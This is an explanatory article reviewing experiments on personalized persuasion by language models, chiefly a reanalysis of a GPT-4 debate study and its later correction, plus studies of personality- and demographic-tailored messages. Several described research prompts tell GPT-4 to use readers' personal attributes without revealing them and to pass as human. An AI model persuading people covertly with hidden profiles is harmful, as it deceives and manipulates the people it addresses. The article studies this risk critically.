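# Personalized AI persuasion and the Reddit ChangeMyView experiment

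## What personalized persuasion is and how experiments measure it

Personalized AI persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to change what a particular person believes or does, using facts about that person. These facts range from age and political party to a personality profile that software has guessed from the person's online activity. Advertisers and campaigners have long matched messages to audiences, but language models made it practical to write a new message for every reader. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether such messages persuade people better than ordinary ones. Most of these experiments used paid participants who knew they were in a study. The best-known exception is the experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran covertly in 2024 and 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people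 post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and personalization

Most of this research defines persuasion as influence on someone's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion, which works by threats, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which relies on biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. It treats deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a kind of manipulation.

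A speaker often uses rational persuasion and manipulation at once. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Other experts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, look at whether the target is fully aware of the influence and understands it. The idea that manipulation "bypasses reason" also has problems. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people believe what a witness tells them without consciously reasoning about it, yet hardly anyone would call testimony manipulation.

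Personalization makes it harder to separate rational persuasion from manipulation. A message can consist entirely of true and relevant facts, chosen using a profile that the reader does not know exists. Its contents look like rational persuasion, but the reader's unawareness of the profile makes it look like manipulation. The experiments mostly don't address this question and measure only how much people's views changed. Even Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call their score "persuasive efficacy", since a change of mind after a conversation may result from honest argument rather than tricks.

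Personalization means giving the persuader information about one person so that it can fit its arguments to that person. Microtargeting is the older and broader practice of sending people or groups different persuasive messages based on data about them. For example, a campaign that has six finished advertisements and shows hunters the one about gun rights is microtargeting, even though it writes nothing new for them.

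Personalizing a message with a language model takes few steps. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked participants for personal details, and their software inserted some of these into a request to GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available model. The request included the attributes of "person X" and an instruction to write an argument of around 200 words that would persuade person X to take a given position. The model also had standing instructions to let the details guide its arguments and tone, never to mention them, and to try to pass for a human.

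### What the persuader knows about its target

Researchers use the term "personal attributes" for the facts that go into such a request. Demographic attributes are the most common, and experimenters collect them with a questionnaire. Hackenburg and Margetts collected seven demographic attributes (age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation and location), along with party, ideology and political engagement. They chose these attributes partly because a real campaign could find them in voter databases.

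Personality usually means the "Big Five" traits of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these with long questionnaires, which advertisers can't expect millions of people to fill in. Opinions are easier to get because people state them in survey answers, earlier in a conversation, or in public posts.

Everything else has to be inferred. Software can estimate attributes from what people click, read or write. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a much-repeated result that an algorithm with 300 of someone's Facebook "likes" can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. But an inference can be wrong for the individual, and the system then tailors its message to traits that person doesn't have.

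### AI against people, and AI with data against AI without

Researchers study whether an AI persuades better than a person does, and whether an AI persuades better when it has information about the person it is talking to. Reports often merge these two questions, and an example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that four groups rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, either after an attempt to persuade them or after no attempt.

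| Persuader | What it knows | Average agreement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Human | The topic | 54 |
| AI | The topic | 60 |
| AI | The topic and the reader's attributes | 60.5 |

Without personal data, the AI beats the human by 6 points. Personal data add half a point, which an experiment of ordinary size could not distinguish from zero. A researcher who tested only the human group and the personalized AI would find a gap of 6.5 points, and a headline writer would probably credit all of it to the personal data. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the people it was debating. That comparison combines both effects. Separating them requires a generic condition, in which the AI knows only the topic.

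Some evidence bears almost entirely on the first question. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The gap between the two groups was 0.02 times the typical spread of people's answers, which is close to zero. Only one of their twelve comparisons involved personalization. Individual results varied widely, and the models tested, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, are now old. More recent work leans further towards AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, mentions a preprint in which chatbots were better than experienced campaigners at getting people to give money.

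An experiment can measure the effects of both AI authorship and personalization by varying them independently. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short appeals for cancer charities, half written by people and half by GPT-4.5, and varied whether the appeal fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants had a ten-cent bonus to keep or give away. In the first study, AI appeals drew an average of 14.2% of the bonus and human appeals 12.7%, and personalized appeals did not do significantly better than generic ones. In the second, AI appeals drew 13.3% and human appeals 10.5%, and personalized appeals outperformed generic ones, 13.7% to 11.1%. The personalization figures from the second study combine human and AI appeals, so they don't isolate how much personalization helped the AI.

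Whether AI is "better than humans" also depends on which humans it is compared with. Caffier and colleagues reused the same AI appeals in both studies but changed the human writers, from people with academic training in behavioural science to lay people competing for a cash prize. Neither group consisted of professional fundraisers.

### Three baselines for a personalized message

Researchers test a personalized message by comparing it with an alternative. Hackenburg and Margetts made all three of the usual comparisons in one experiment with 8,587 people and four political issues.

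Personalized messages raised agreement by an average of 4.83 percentage points compared with a control group that read no message. This shows that the messages persuaded people, but it is not evidence that personalization helped, because a competent generic argument would also have persuaded them.

Participants who read a generic message, written by GPT-4 with the same task but no personal data, ended 6.20 points above the no-message group. Comparing the personalized messages with these generic ones measures how much the personal data add. The personalized messages did slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily explain.

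The remaining group read a mismatched message, one that GPT-4 had tailored to attributes the reader did not have, and gained 3.12 points. Researchers include such messages to check that the effect of personalization comes from the fit between message and reader, and not from some side effect of asking a model to tailor its writing. But a mismatched message can be less persuasive than a generic one, so a personalized message can beat it without beating the generic one. On support for NATO, the generic message gained 8.37 points, personalized messages 5.62, and mismatched ones 0.96. Without the generic result, the gap between the other two would look like strong evidence for microtargeting.

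A study that compares only matched with mismatched messages can show that fit affects persuasion, but not that a persuader gains anything by collecting data about readers. Quite a few studies have this design, including *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which compared political advertisements that matched a reader's openness to experience with ones that did not.

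### Measuring whether anyone changed their mind

The percentage-point effects above are differences in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who faced a persuader and a control group. If the control group averages 50 and the others 60, the effect is 10 points. That could mean everyone shifted by 10 points or one person in five shifted by 50. The effect also depends on people's starting views. Hackenburg and Margetts's participants already overwhelmingly supported renewable energy, and no kind of message had a detectable effect on that issue.

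Researchers often report an odds ratio for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a purchase or a signature. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from a 50% chance to 60%, or from 10 purchases per 100,000 people to 15. The ratio alone does not show how much the chance changed. It also depends on the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to a set of one-sided information cards, so an odds ratio of 1 in their study means that the AI did no better than the cards, which may themselves have persuaded people.

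Behavior is harder to fake than survey answers. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to sign petitions, donate part of a bonus to a cause, or stake money on an investment plan. The sums in such experiments are small, though, and someone who gives away four cents of a ten-cent windfall might not give forty dollars.

The weakest way to measure persuasion is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Hölbling and colleagues caution that such ratings may overstate real influence. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

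### Targeting before language models

The best-known early field evidence comes from Facebook advertising experiments by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook did not let them target users by personality, but it did let them target by likes, and a database of personality tests told them which likes went with which traits ("Stargate" with introversion, "Making People Laugh" with extraversion). They showed women beauty advertisements written for introverts or for extraverts. The odds of a purchase were 1.54 times higher when the advertisement matched the woman's personality than when it was mismatched. Purchases were rare, with 390 among 3.1 million people, or about 15 per 100,000 with a match and 10 without. Only one campaign, for a mobile game, used a company's standard advertisement as the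 comparison, and there the odds ratio for installing the game was 1.15. A few months later the Cambridge Analytica affair made the method notorious. An academic's personality-quiz app had collected data on its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people, and he had sold profiles of some 30 million American voters to the consultancy, which worked on US election campaigns. After a three-year investigation, the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), reported that the firm had used mostly off-the-shelf methods, that its own staff doubted their accuracy, and that it had no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries. The ICO was investigating how the firm handled data and did not establish whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote.

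Political scientists had reasons to doubt microtargeting. It helps only if different people respond to different messages, and much of the research that Hackenburg and Margetts review suggests that a good political message moves most groups in roughly the same way. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with video advertisements on two US policies. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* reports that targeting by a single attribute could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but that adding further attributes brought no extra benefit. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* argues that studies of average effects can miss large effects on the particular groups a campaign aims at. In all of this work, however, somebody had to make the advertisements, which limited how many there could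 be. Matz and colleagues had ten for the 3.1 million people in their beauty campaign. Hackenburg and Margetts's software had GPT-4 write a new argument for each reader while that reader waited, and Caffier and colleagues put the cost of such tailoring at "virtually" nothing. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* warns of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's weaknesses and write to them with no human involved. Simon cites an estimate that, including the expense of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 through traditional campaigning.

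## The debate experiment in which GPT-4 knew its opponent's demographics

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested personalization in live debates, whereas participants in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment read a single message and could not reply. In the debate study, 900 Americans argued online for ten minutes, some against GPT-4 and some against another person, and in half of the debates the opponent received six facts about the participant. The headline result was that GPT-4 with those facts persuaded people better than human opponents did, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the facts. The paper also reported a direct test of the personal data alone, but Salvi and colleagues corrected that test in September 2026, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

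### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited participants between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone first filled in a short survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned each person who had finished the survey an opponent, a topic and a side to argue. Participants' own views did not affect the assignment, so someone who wanted to abolish the penny might have to argue for keeping it.

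Before they learned which side they would argue, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards, they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a person or an AI. The researchers then told them which it was.

The experiment had 12 conditions in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, either had the participant's survey answers or did not, and debated a topic from a group with low, medium or high "opinion strength". Each condition had 50 debates, five on each of ten topics, for a total of 600. Half the debates were between two humans, so the experiment involved 900 people. When a human opponent had access to personal data, only one debater could see the other's answers, and the analysis used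 only the ratings of the debater who could not.

An early version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers chose the 30 topics. They paid online workers to rate 60 propositions, dropped the 10 on which the workers agreed most, and then dropped the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the rest by strength, which is the average distance between the workers' ratings and the neutral score of 3. If half the workers answer 1 and half answer 5, the strength is 2, and if they all answer 3, it is 0.

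The early version also includes the instructions for GPT-4. The model, a June 2023 version, had to write only one or two sentences at each stage and could not address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. For the personalized debates, the researchers added the six attributes to the prompt, with the word "important!" next to political orientation. They told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to be more persuasive, but never to mention the attributes or reveal that it had them. The personalization was limited to these additions to the prompt, and GPT-4 had no special training for the task, no personality profile and no record of what the person had said before.

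### How the researchers measured a change of mind

Since some participants argued for a proposition and others against it, a higher rating could mean opposite things. The researchers therefore converted every rating into agreement with the opponent's side. If A is the original rating, they used

- 6 − A for participants who argued for the proposition
- A for participants who argued against it.

If someone argues for keeping the penny and their rating falls from 4 to 3, their rating on the converted scale rises from 2 to 3, one step towards their opponent.

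The main analysis estimates how much each kind of opponent multiplies the odds that a participant's final converted rating is above a given point on the scale. The baseline is a debate between two humans who have no personal data about each other. The model uses the same multiplier for each point from 1 to 4 and adjusts for the participant's rating before the debate.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without data | 95% confidence interval | P value |
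|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Only the result for GPT-4 with personal data is significant by that standard. GPT-4 in the generic condition may have been somewhat more or somewhat less persuasive than a human opponent.

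Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis to estimate how far opinions moved, though they consider it less suitable for a five-point scale because the steps may not be equally large. The estimated gap between personalized GPT-4 and the human baseline was 0.36 points, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.60. That is about a third of one step on the scale, such as from "neutral" to "agree".

The experiment had no group that skipped the debate, so it can't show how much any opponent changed people's minds compared with no debate. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants on average moved away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to defend. This fits earlier research in which people's opinions hardened after they expressed them. In the early version of the paper, the researchers suggested that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing their own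 arguments before seeing their opponent's. Some of personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans may therefore have come from counteracting this self-persuasion.

### Strong opinions

The advantage of personalized GPT-4 over the human baseline was significant for low- and medium-strength topics but not for high-strength ones, where it was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). This doesn't show that the method fails on people who feel strongly. Each group of topics had only a third of the debates, so its estimates are much less precise, and the interval for high-strength topics includes the overall figure of 81.2%. Salvi and colleagues also repeated the analysis they had originally planned, which left out humans with personal data, and they describe the effect in that analysis as significant across all topic groups.

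In the early version of the paper, Salvi and colleagues reported that the topic groups "correlate very poorly" with how strong the debaters' own opinions were before the debate. Abortion and the death penalty were both in the low-strength group, while school uniforms were in the high-strength group. The sorting depended on about 20 raters per topic, and it measured how far their answers were from neutral, not how much they cared.

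### Whether the personal data helped GPT-4

GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans when it had its opponent's personal data, but not significantly more persuasive when it didn't. Determining whether the data made the difference requires a direct comparison of the two GPT-4 conditions, because one result can be significant and another not even when the two barely differ.

The original article concluded that GPT-4 with its opponent's demographic data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it, and reported the difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) replaced that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected increase in the odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

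The size of the estimate did not depend on the error, and anyone can check it from the two results against the human baseline. An increase of 81.2% means that the odds are 1.812 times as high, and an increase of 21.9% means 1.219 times as high. Dividing one by the other gives

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

so the odds with personal data were about 49% higher than without them. If these estimates were exactly right, personal data would account for most of GPT-4's advantage over humans. But they are far from exact. The true benefit of the data could be nothing at all, or it could be more than a doubling of the odds.

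The researchers plausibly blame the small number of debates. Each GPT-4 condition had 150, and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many they would need. A rough calculation from the width of the interval suggests they would have needed about 350 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 49%. The corrected result is therefore weak evidence that personalization helps, and it isn't evidence that it doesn't.

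Even after the correction, Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, a claim they probably should have dropped. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the data, and humans' odds were 15.7% lower, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. To support the claim, they would need to test whether the two changes differ from each other, and the correction doesn't report such a test. The humans were also at a disadvantage because they had to read six facts about a stranger, think of a way to use them and type an argument before the timer ran out. In *AI's new power of persuasion*, a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team ran the study, co-author Robert West says that models do better because they have learned from an enormous number of online arguments. That may be right, but this experiment can't distinguish it from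 the effect of the time limit.

Anything written about the study before September 2026 is likely to repeat the original claim. For example, Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* that personalized GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than any other opponent. EPFL's article and other coverage from 2024 use older figures, 81.7% and 820 participants, from an early version of the paper that the researchers released while they were still collecting the last 40 debates.

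### What 64.4% and 81.2% mean

The abstract of the paper gives the main result in two forms. One is the increase of 81.2% in the odds. The other is that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, in pairs of debates where the AI and the human were not equally persuasive. These are the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 1.812 / 2.812 ≈ 64.4%.

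An 81.2% increase in odds corresponds to a smaller percentage increase in probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of people with the same initial opinion end up on their opponent's side of neutral after debating a human. Their odds of doing so are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of about 0.78 for those who debated personalized GPT-4, which is a probability of about 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

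Now pair each person who debated GPT-4 with someone who debated a human.

| Who ended up on their opponent's side | Share of pairs (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Only the person who debated GPT-4 | 31% |
| Only the person who debated a human | 17% |
| Both or neither | 53% |

GPT-4 did better in 31% of the pairs, the human did better in 17%, and more than half were ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4 did better in about 31 of every 48 pairs, or 64.4% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The real share of ties depends on how opinions were distributed and cannot be calculated from the 64.4% figure.

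The 64.4% figure excludes ties, but people often leave that out. Salvi himself told Dolan in an interview that GPT-4 was more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time". *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), a paper on personalized advertising, gives the result as roughly two-thirds of trials. The phrase "64% more persuasive" is even less accurate, because it treats a share of wins as an increase. Two equally good opponents would each win 50% of the pairs that were not ties, so the baseline for 64.4% is 50%, not zero.

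The 81.2% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with a human debater, so it does not measure the benefit of personalization alone. The estimated effect of the demographic data alone is 48.7%, with an interval that includes zero.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, made this mistake when they planned an experiment of their own. They describe 81.2% as the increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". It is an increase in odds, not probability, and it isn't the effect of personalization. In the invented example above, the probability rises from 30% to 44%, which is an increase of less than half. To decide how many participants they needed, they converted the odds ratio into a standardized effect size, the difference between groups divided by the typical spread of people's answers:

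ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33.

Using the estimate for personal data alone, 1.487, would have given an effect size of about 0.22 instead of 0.33. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so a study planned for 0.33 needs fewer than half as many people as one planned for 0.22. A researcher who uses the 81.2% figure to plan a test of personalization will probably recruit too few people to detect its effect.

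### What GPT-4 did with the information

If personal data did help GPT-4, nobody knows how. Salvi and colleagues ran the debates through software that counts words in categories such as pronouns, emotional language and markers of analytical thinking. GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts than people did, while people told more stories, appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent and expressed more support. People also wrote texts that were easier to read and longer, though the difference in length was partly due to GPT-4's instructions. But GPT-4's texts scored almost the same on these measures whether or not it had personal data.

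The researchers suspect the demographic data changed which arguments GPT-4 chose rather than how it worded them. Their software would mostly fail to detect this, because an argument about economic growth and an argument about inequality can have the same number of pronouns and sound equally analytical.

Bailey reports in *Chatbots Win the Debate* that when GPT-4 argued to a middle-aged white Republican man that the government should pay every citizen a basic income, it emphasized that the policy would increase economic growth and give people the freedom to invest in skills and businesses. Salvi told Dolan that with Democrats, GPT-4 presented the same policy as a way to reduce inequality. A human campaigner would probably pick the same arguments for each party. The example shows that GPT-4 could follow the instruction to use someone's politics, but not how often it did so or whether people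 found the tailored arguments more convincing.

In the original discussion, the researchers asked why demographic data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive when its texts looked so similar with and without it. The correction also makes that question less pressing, because the data may have made little difference.

### People usually recognized the AI

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly said their opponent was an AI. Those who debated a human were right only 52% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4's persuasiveness therefore did not depend on being mistaken for a person, at least among participants who knew they were in an experiment and might be facing an AI.

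Salvi and colleagues found that people who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position, with 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement (interval 3.0% to 83.3%). Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine because no person gets the satisfaction of winning. But participants guessed whether their opponent was an AI after the debate, so the experiment can't rule out that they found the arguments impressive and concluded that an AI must have written them.

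When the researchers adjusted for what people believed about their opponent, personalized GPT-4's advantage over the human baseline fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%. They take this as a sign that the advantage came from the quality of the arguments. It is some evidence for that, but the debate itself may have caused those beliefs, in which case adjusting for them can distort the result in either direction.

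### How far the results apply outside the experiment

Assigning sides at random let the researchers compare opponents fairly, but it also meant that many humans defended positions they did not believe, which might have made them weak opponents. Salvi and colleagues checked this by looking only at opponents whose assigned side matched their prior opinion. Personalized GPT-4 still had an advantage, of 122.8%, but so few debates remained that the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. This supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

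The people whose opinions the researchers measured were also assigned sides at random, so someone who favors free college might have had to argue against it. For that person, "moving towards the opponent" would have meant returning to their own view. The analysis adjusts for people's initial ratings, but the setup is still quite different from trying to change the mind of someone who is defending what they believe.

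The human opponents were ordinary paid participants rather than professional campaigners or trained debaters, so "superhuman" is a strong word for GPT-4's performance. Participants received about $3 for completing a debate. Only 4.8% of the sample was 65 or older. The researchers also replaced 20 debates that showed signs of a human participant using an AI or copying text, and they may have missed other cases.

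The debates had a timer and three fixed stages, which arguments on social media rarely have, and people on social media often know something about whoever they are arguing with. The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They measured opinions right after the debate, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted.

The experiment is a poor guide to what AI can do now because GPT-4 is an old model and its replies were short. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models that wrote an average of 294 words per reply. The models moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary paid participants, and also outperformed elite debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and made it respond at human speed, it only tied with elite debaters who had practiced against it.

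That suggests the limit of one or two sentences held GPT-4 back, but the limit is probably not the whole explanation. Even with short replies, the newer AI matched debaters who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary participants, while GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly beat ordinary participants. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different topics and formats, but Salvi and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 without personal data was roughly equal to a human still should not be taken as a description of current models.

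The effect of these limits on the value of personal data is harder to judge. With only one or two sentences, GPT-4 could make perhaps one point, so knowing which point would appeal to a particular person might have been especially useful. A model that can write 300 words can include arguments about both growth and inequality, and let the reader respond to whichever they prefer. But a newer model might make better use of the same six facts, and a longer conversation would give it more chances to do so. The experiment didn't vary the model or the length of the replies, so it can't show which of these effects is larger.

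### Has anyone replicated it?

No direct replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The researchers have released their debates, so others can check the analysis, but a replication would need new participants.

Other teams have reused parts of the experiment. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses propositions from the study in conversations between people and GPT-5 or other recent models. Its main group discussing these topics with GPT-5 in the standard format completed only 32 conversations, and the paper was not designed to repeat the comparison between an AI with personal data and one without.

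Dalmiere and colleagues chose ten of the propositions because many people in the original experiment had changed their minds about them. The personalized texts that GPT-4 wrote for their participants changed opinions, on average, no more than a neutral text did. The result is discouraging for personalized GPT-4, but it is not a failed replication, because participants could not argue back and there was no human opponent. There was also no generic GPT-4 text, so the experiment could not measure what the personal data added. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes much larger UK experiments that did make that comparison, in conversations, and found a much smaller gain from personalization than the original experiment did.

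## Written messages matched to personality or demographics

Readers can't argue back with an advertisement, a campaign leaflet or a charity's post. Several teams have had language models tailor such messages to particular readers, with conflicting results. Two papers from early 2024 reported gains from matching a message to the reader's personality. A few months later, Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from matching political messages to demographics, and a second political study had the same result in 2025. The 2024 papers are out of date as evidence about AI, since they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4. Their disagreement still matters because much of it comes from experimental designs that newer studies also use.

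### Matching a message to a personality trait

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total. People had written the advertisements for the 2017 Facebook experiments, which Matz also led, and the new study tested whether a model could write such messages. Its instructions were very short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", with "reserved and quiet" in the version for introverts.

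In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for each end of a personality trait, and then took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extravert's version. Their preference rose by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) for each standard deviation of extraversion, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.63. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure for extraversion fell to 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) and the figure for openness fell from 0.36 to 0.16. Agreeableness made no detectable difference in either experiment. In the repeat, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities, and this did not noticeably weaken the effect.

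In a stricter experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement. A match still raised their rating of the advertisement by 0.25 (0.03 to 0.47), but had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone (0.04; −0.19 to 0.27).

Only the last of the seven experiments included a generic message. That experiment involved 297 people who had taken a personality test for the team six to nine months earlier. For each person, the researchers picked whichever of three traits was furthest from average and had GPT-3.5 write one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both tailored to that trait. The prompt for the generic advertisements named only the product. The researchers had first tried giving the model a whole personality profile, but it wrote one sentence for each trait.

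People who first saw a personalized Rome advertisement were willing to spend $117 more on the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The standardized effect was 0.24, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.47, which barely excludes zero. Everyone saw both versions, and the average difference between a person's two answers was $58. For the sneakers, personalization had no significant effect on ratings or spending.

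The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that personalization helps, but this experiment had no mismatched advertisements, and one written for the wrong personality might also have beaten the generic one. The personalized advertisements may have done better because a more detailed prompt produces livelier text, whoever reads it. The generic Rome advertisement printed in the paper has about 70 words and ends in hashtags, while the three personalized examples have between 95 and about 120 words.

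*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by Almog Simchon, Matthew Edwards and Stephan Lewandowsky (2024), tested matching political advertisements to a single personality trait, openness to experience. The four experiments took place in the UK, the first with 440 people and the others with about 800 each. Participants rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements on a scale from 1 to 5. Two experiments used real Facebook advertisements. For the other two, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote real advertisements to appeal to people high or low in openness.

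The researchers used software to estimate how strongly each text would appeal to open people, and then calculated

mismatch = |z(reader's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. If the reader is one standard deviation above average and the advertisement one below, the mismatch is 2.

| Advertisements | Change in rating per unit of mismatch | 95% interval |
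|---|---|---|
| Real, first experiment | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real, second experiment | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The ChatGPT result is statistically solid but tiny, at three hundredths of a point on a five-point scale. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up across an electorate. They estimate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But their simulation counted people who would rate an advertisement above the midpoint for persuasiveness, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. The size of the estimate also suggests that it is based on the human-written advertisements. The effect for ChatGPT's advertisements was less than half as large.

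The paper describes personalized advertisements as more effective than "nonpersonalized" ones, but it did not compare them with a neutral advertisement. In the AI experiments, participants saw either a version for open people or a version for less open people, never the original. The same group's follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, made the same kind of comparison and found that the advantage persisted despite a pop-up warning.

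### Political messages with a generic comparison

Hackenburg and Margetts included generic messages, which raised agreement by 1.37 percentage points more than the personalized ones did. Their reported P value of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of personalization. Personalization may have helped a little, but probably by less than a point.

The results differed between issues. On sanctions against China, generic messages shifted readers' views by 11.94 points and personalized ones by only 7.29, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When GPT-4 argued against stronger digital privacy rights, personalized messages had a larger effect than generic ones (8.02 points to 6.37), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes shifted views by 8.03 points on that issue, so a good fit between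 message and reader can't explain the personalized messages' larger effect.

Giving GPT-4 more data didn't help much either. The researchers randomly assigned it to receive one, three, five, seven or nine of a person's attributes, and each extra attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. No attribute was significantly more useful than the others.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 barely tailored the messages. Participants said what kind of person would find their message most compelling. Those who received a personalized message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to answer someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or treated a whole group, such as Democrats, as one stereotype. Alternatively, the best argument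 on each of these issues may be the same for nearly everyone.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, made a similar comparison in May 2024, again with GPT-4. They ran one experiment about immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another about political topics in schools, with 1,819. The model argued against whatever view a participant had expressed at the start, and people with neutral views also received an argument for one side. For the personalized messages, it received the participant's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home city, party and ideology. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

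Compared with these controls, the political messages typically moved people's views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and personalized messages were not clearly better than generic ones. Two other groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which also had their personal details. GPT-4 did about as well as a single message when it argued directly, but it often did worst when it asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. Neither conversation had a generic version, so the experiment did not test whether personal details make a chatbot more persuasive.

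Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points, which they describe as enough to find the gains that theories of persuasion predict. But the messages themselves moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, so personalization would have had to make a message roughly 40% to 60% more persuasive to be detected. The experiment would probably have missed a 20% improvement, which a campaign would still value.

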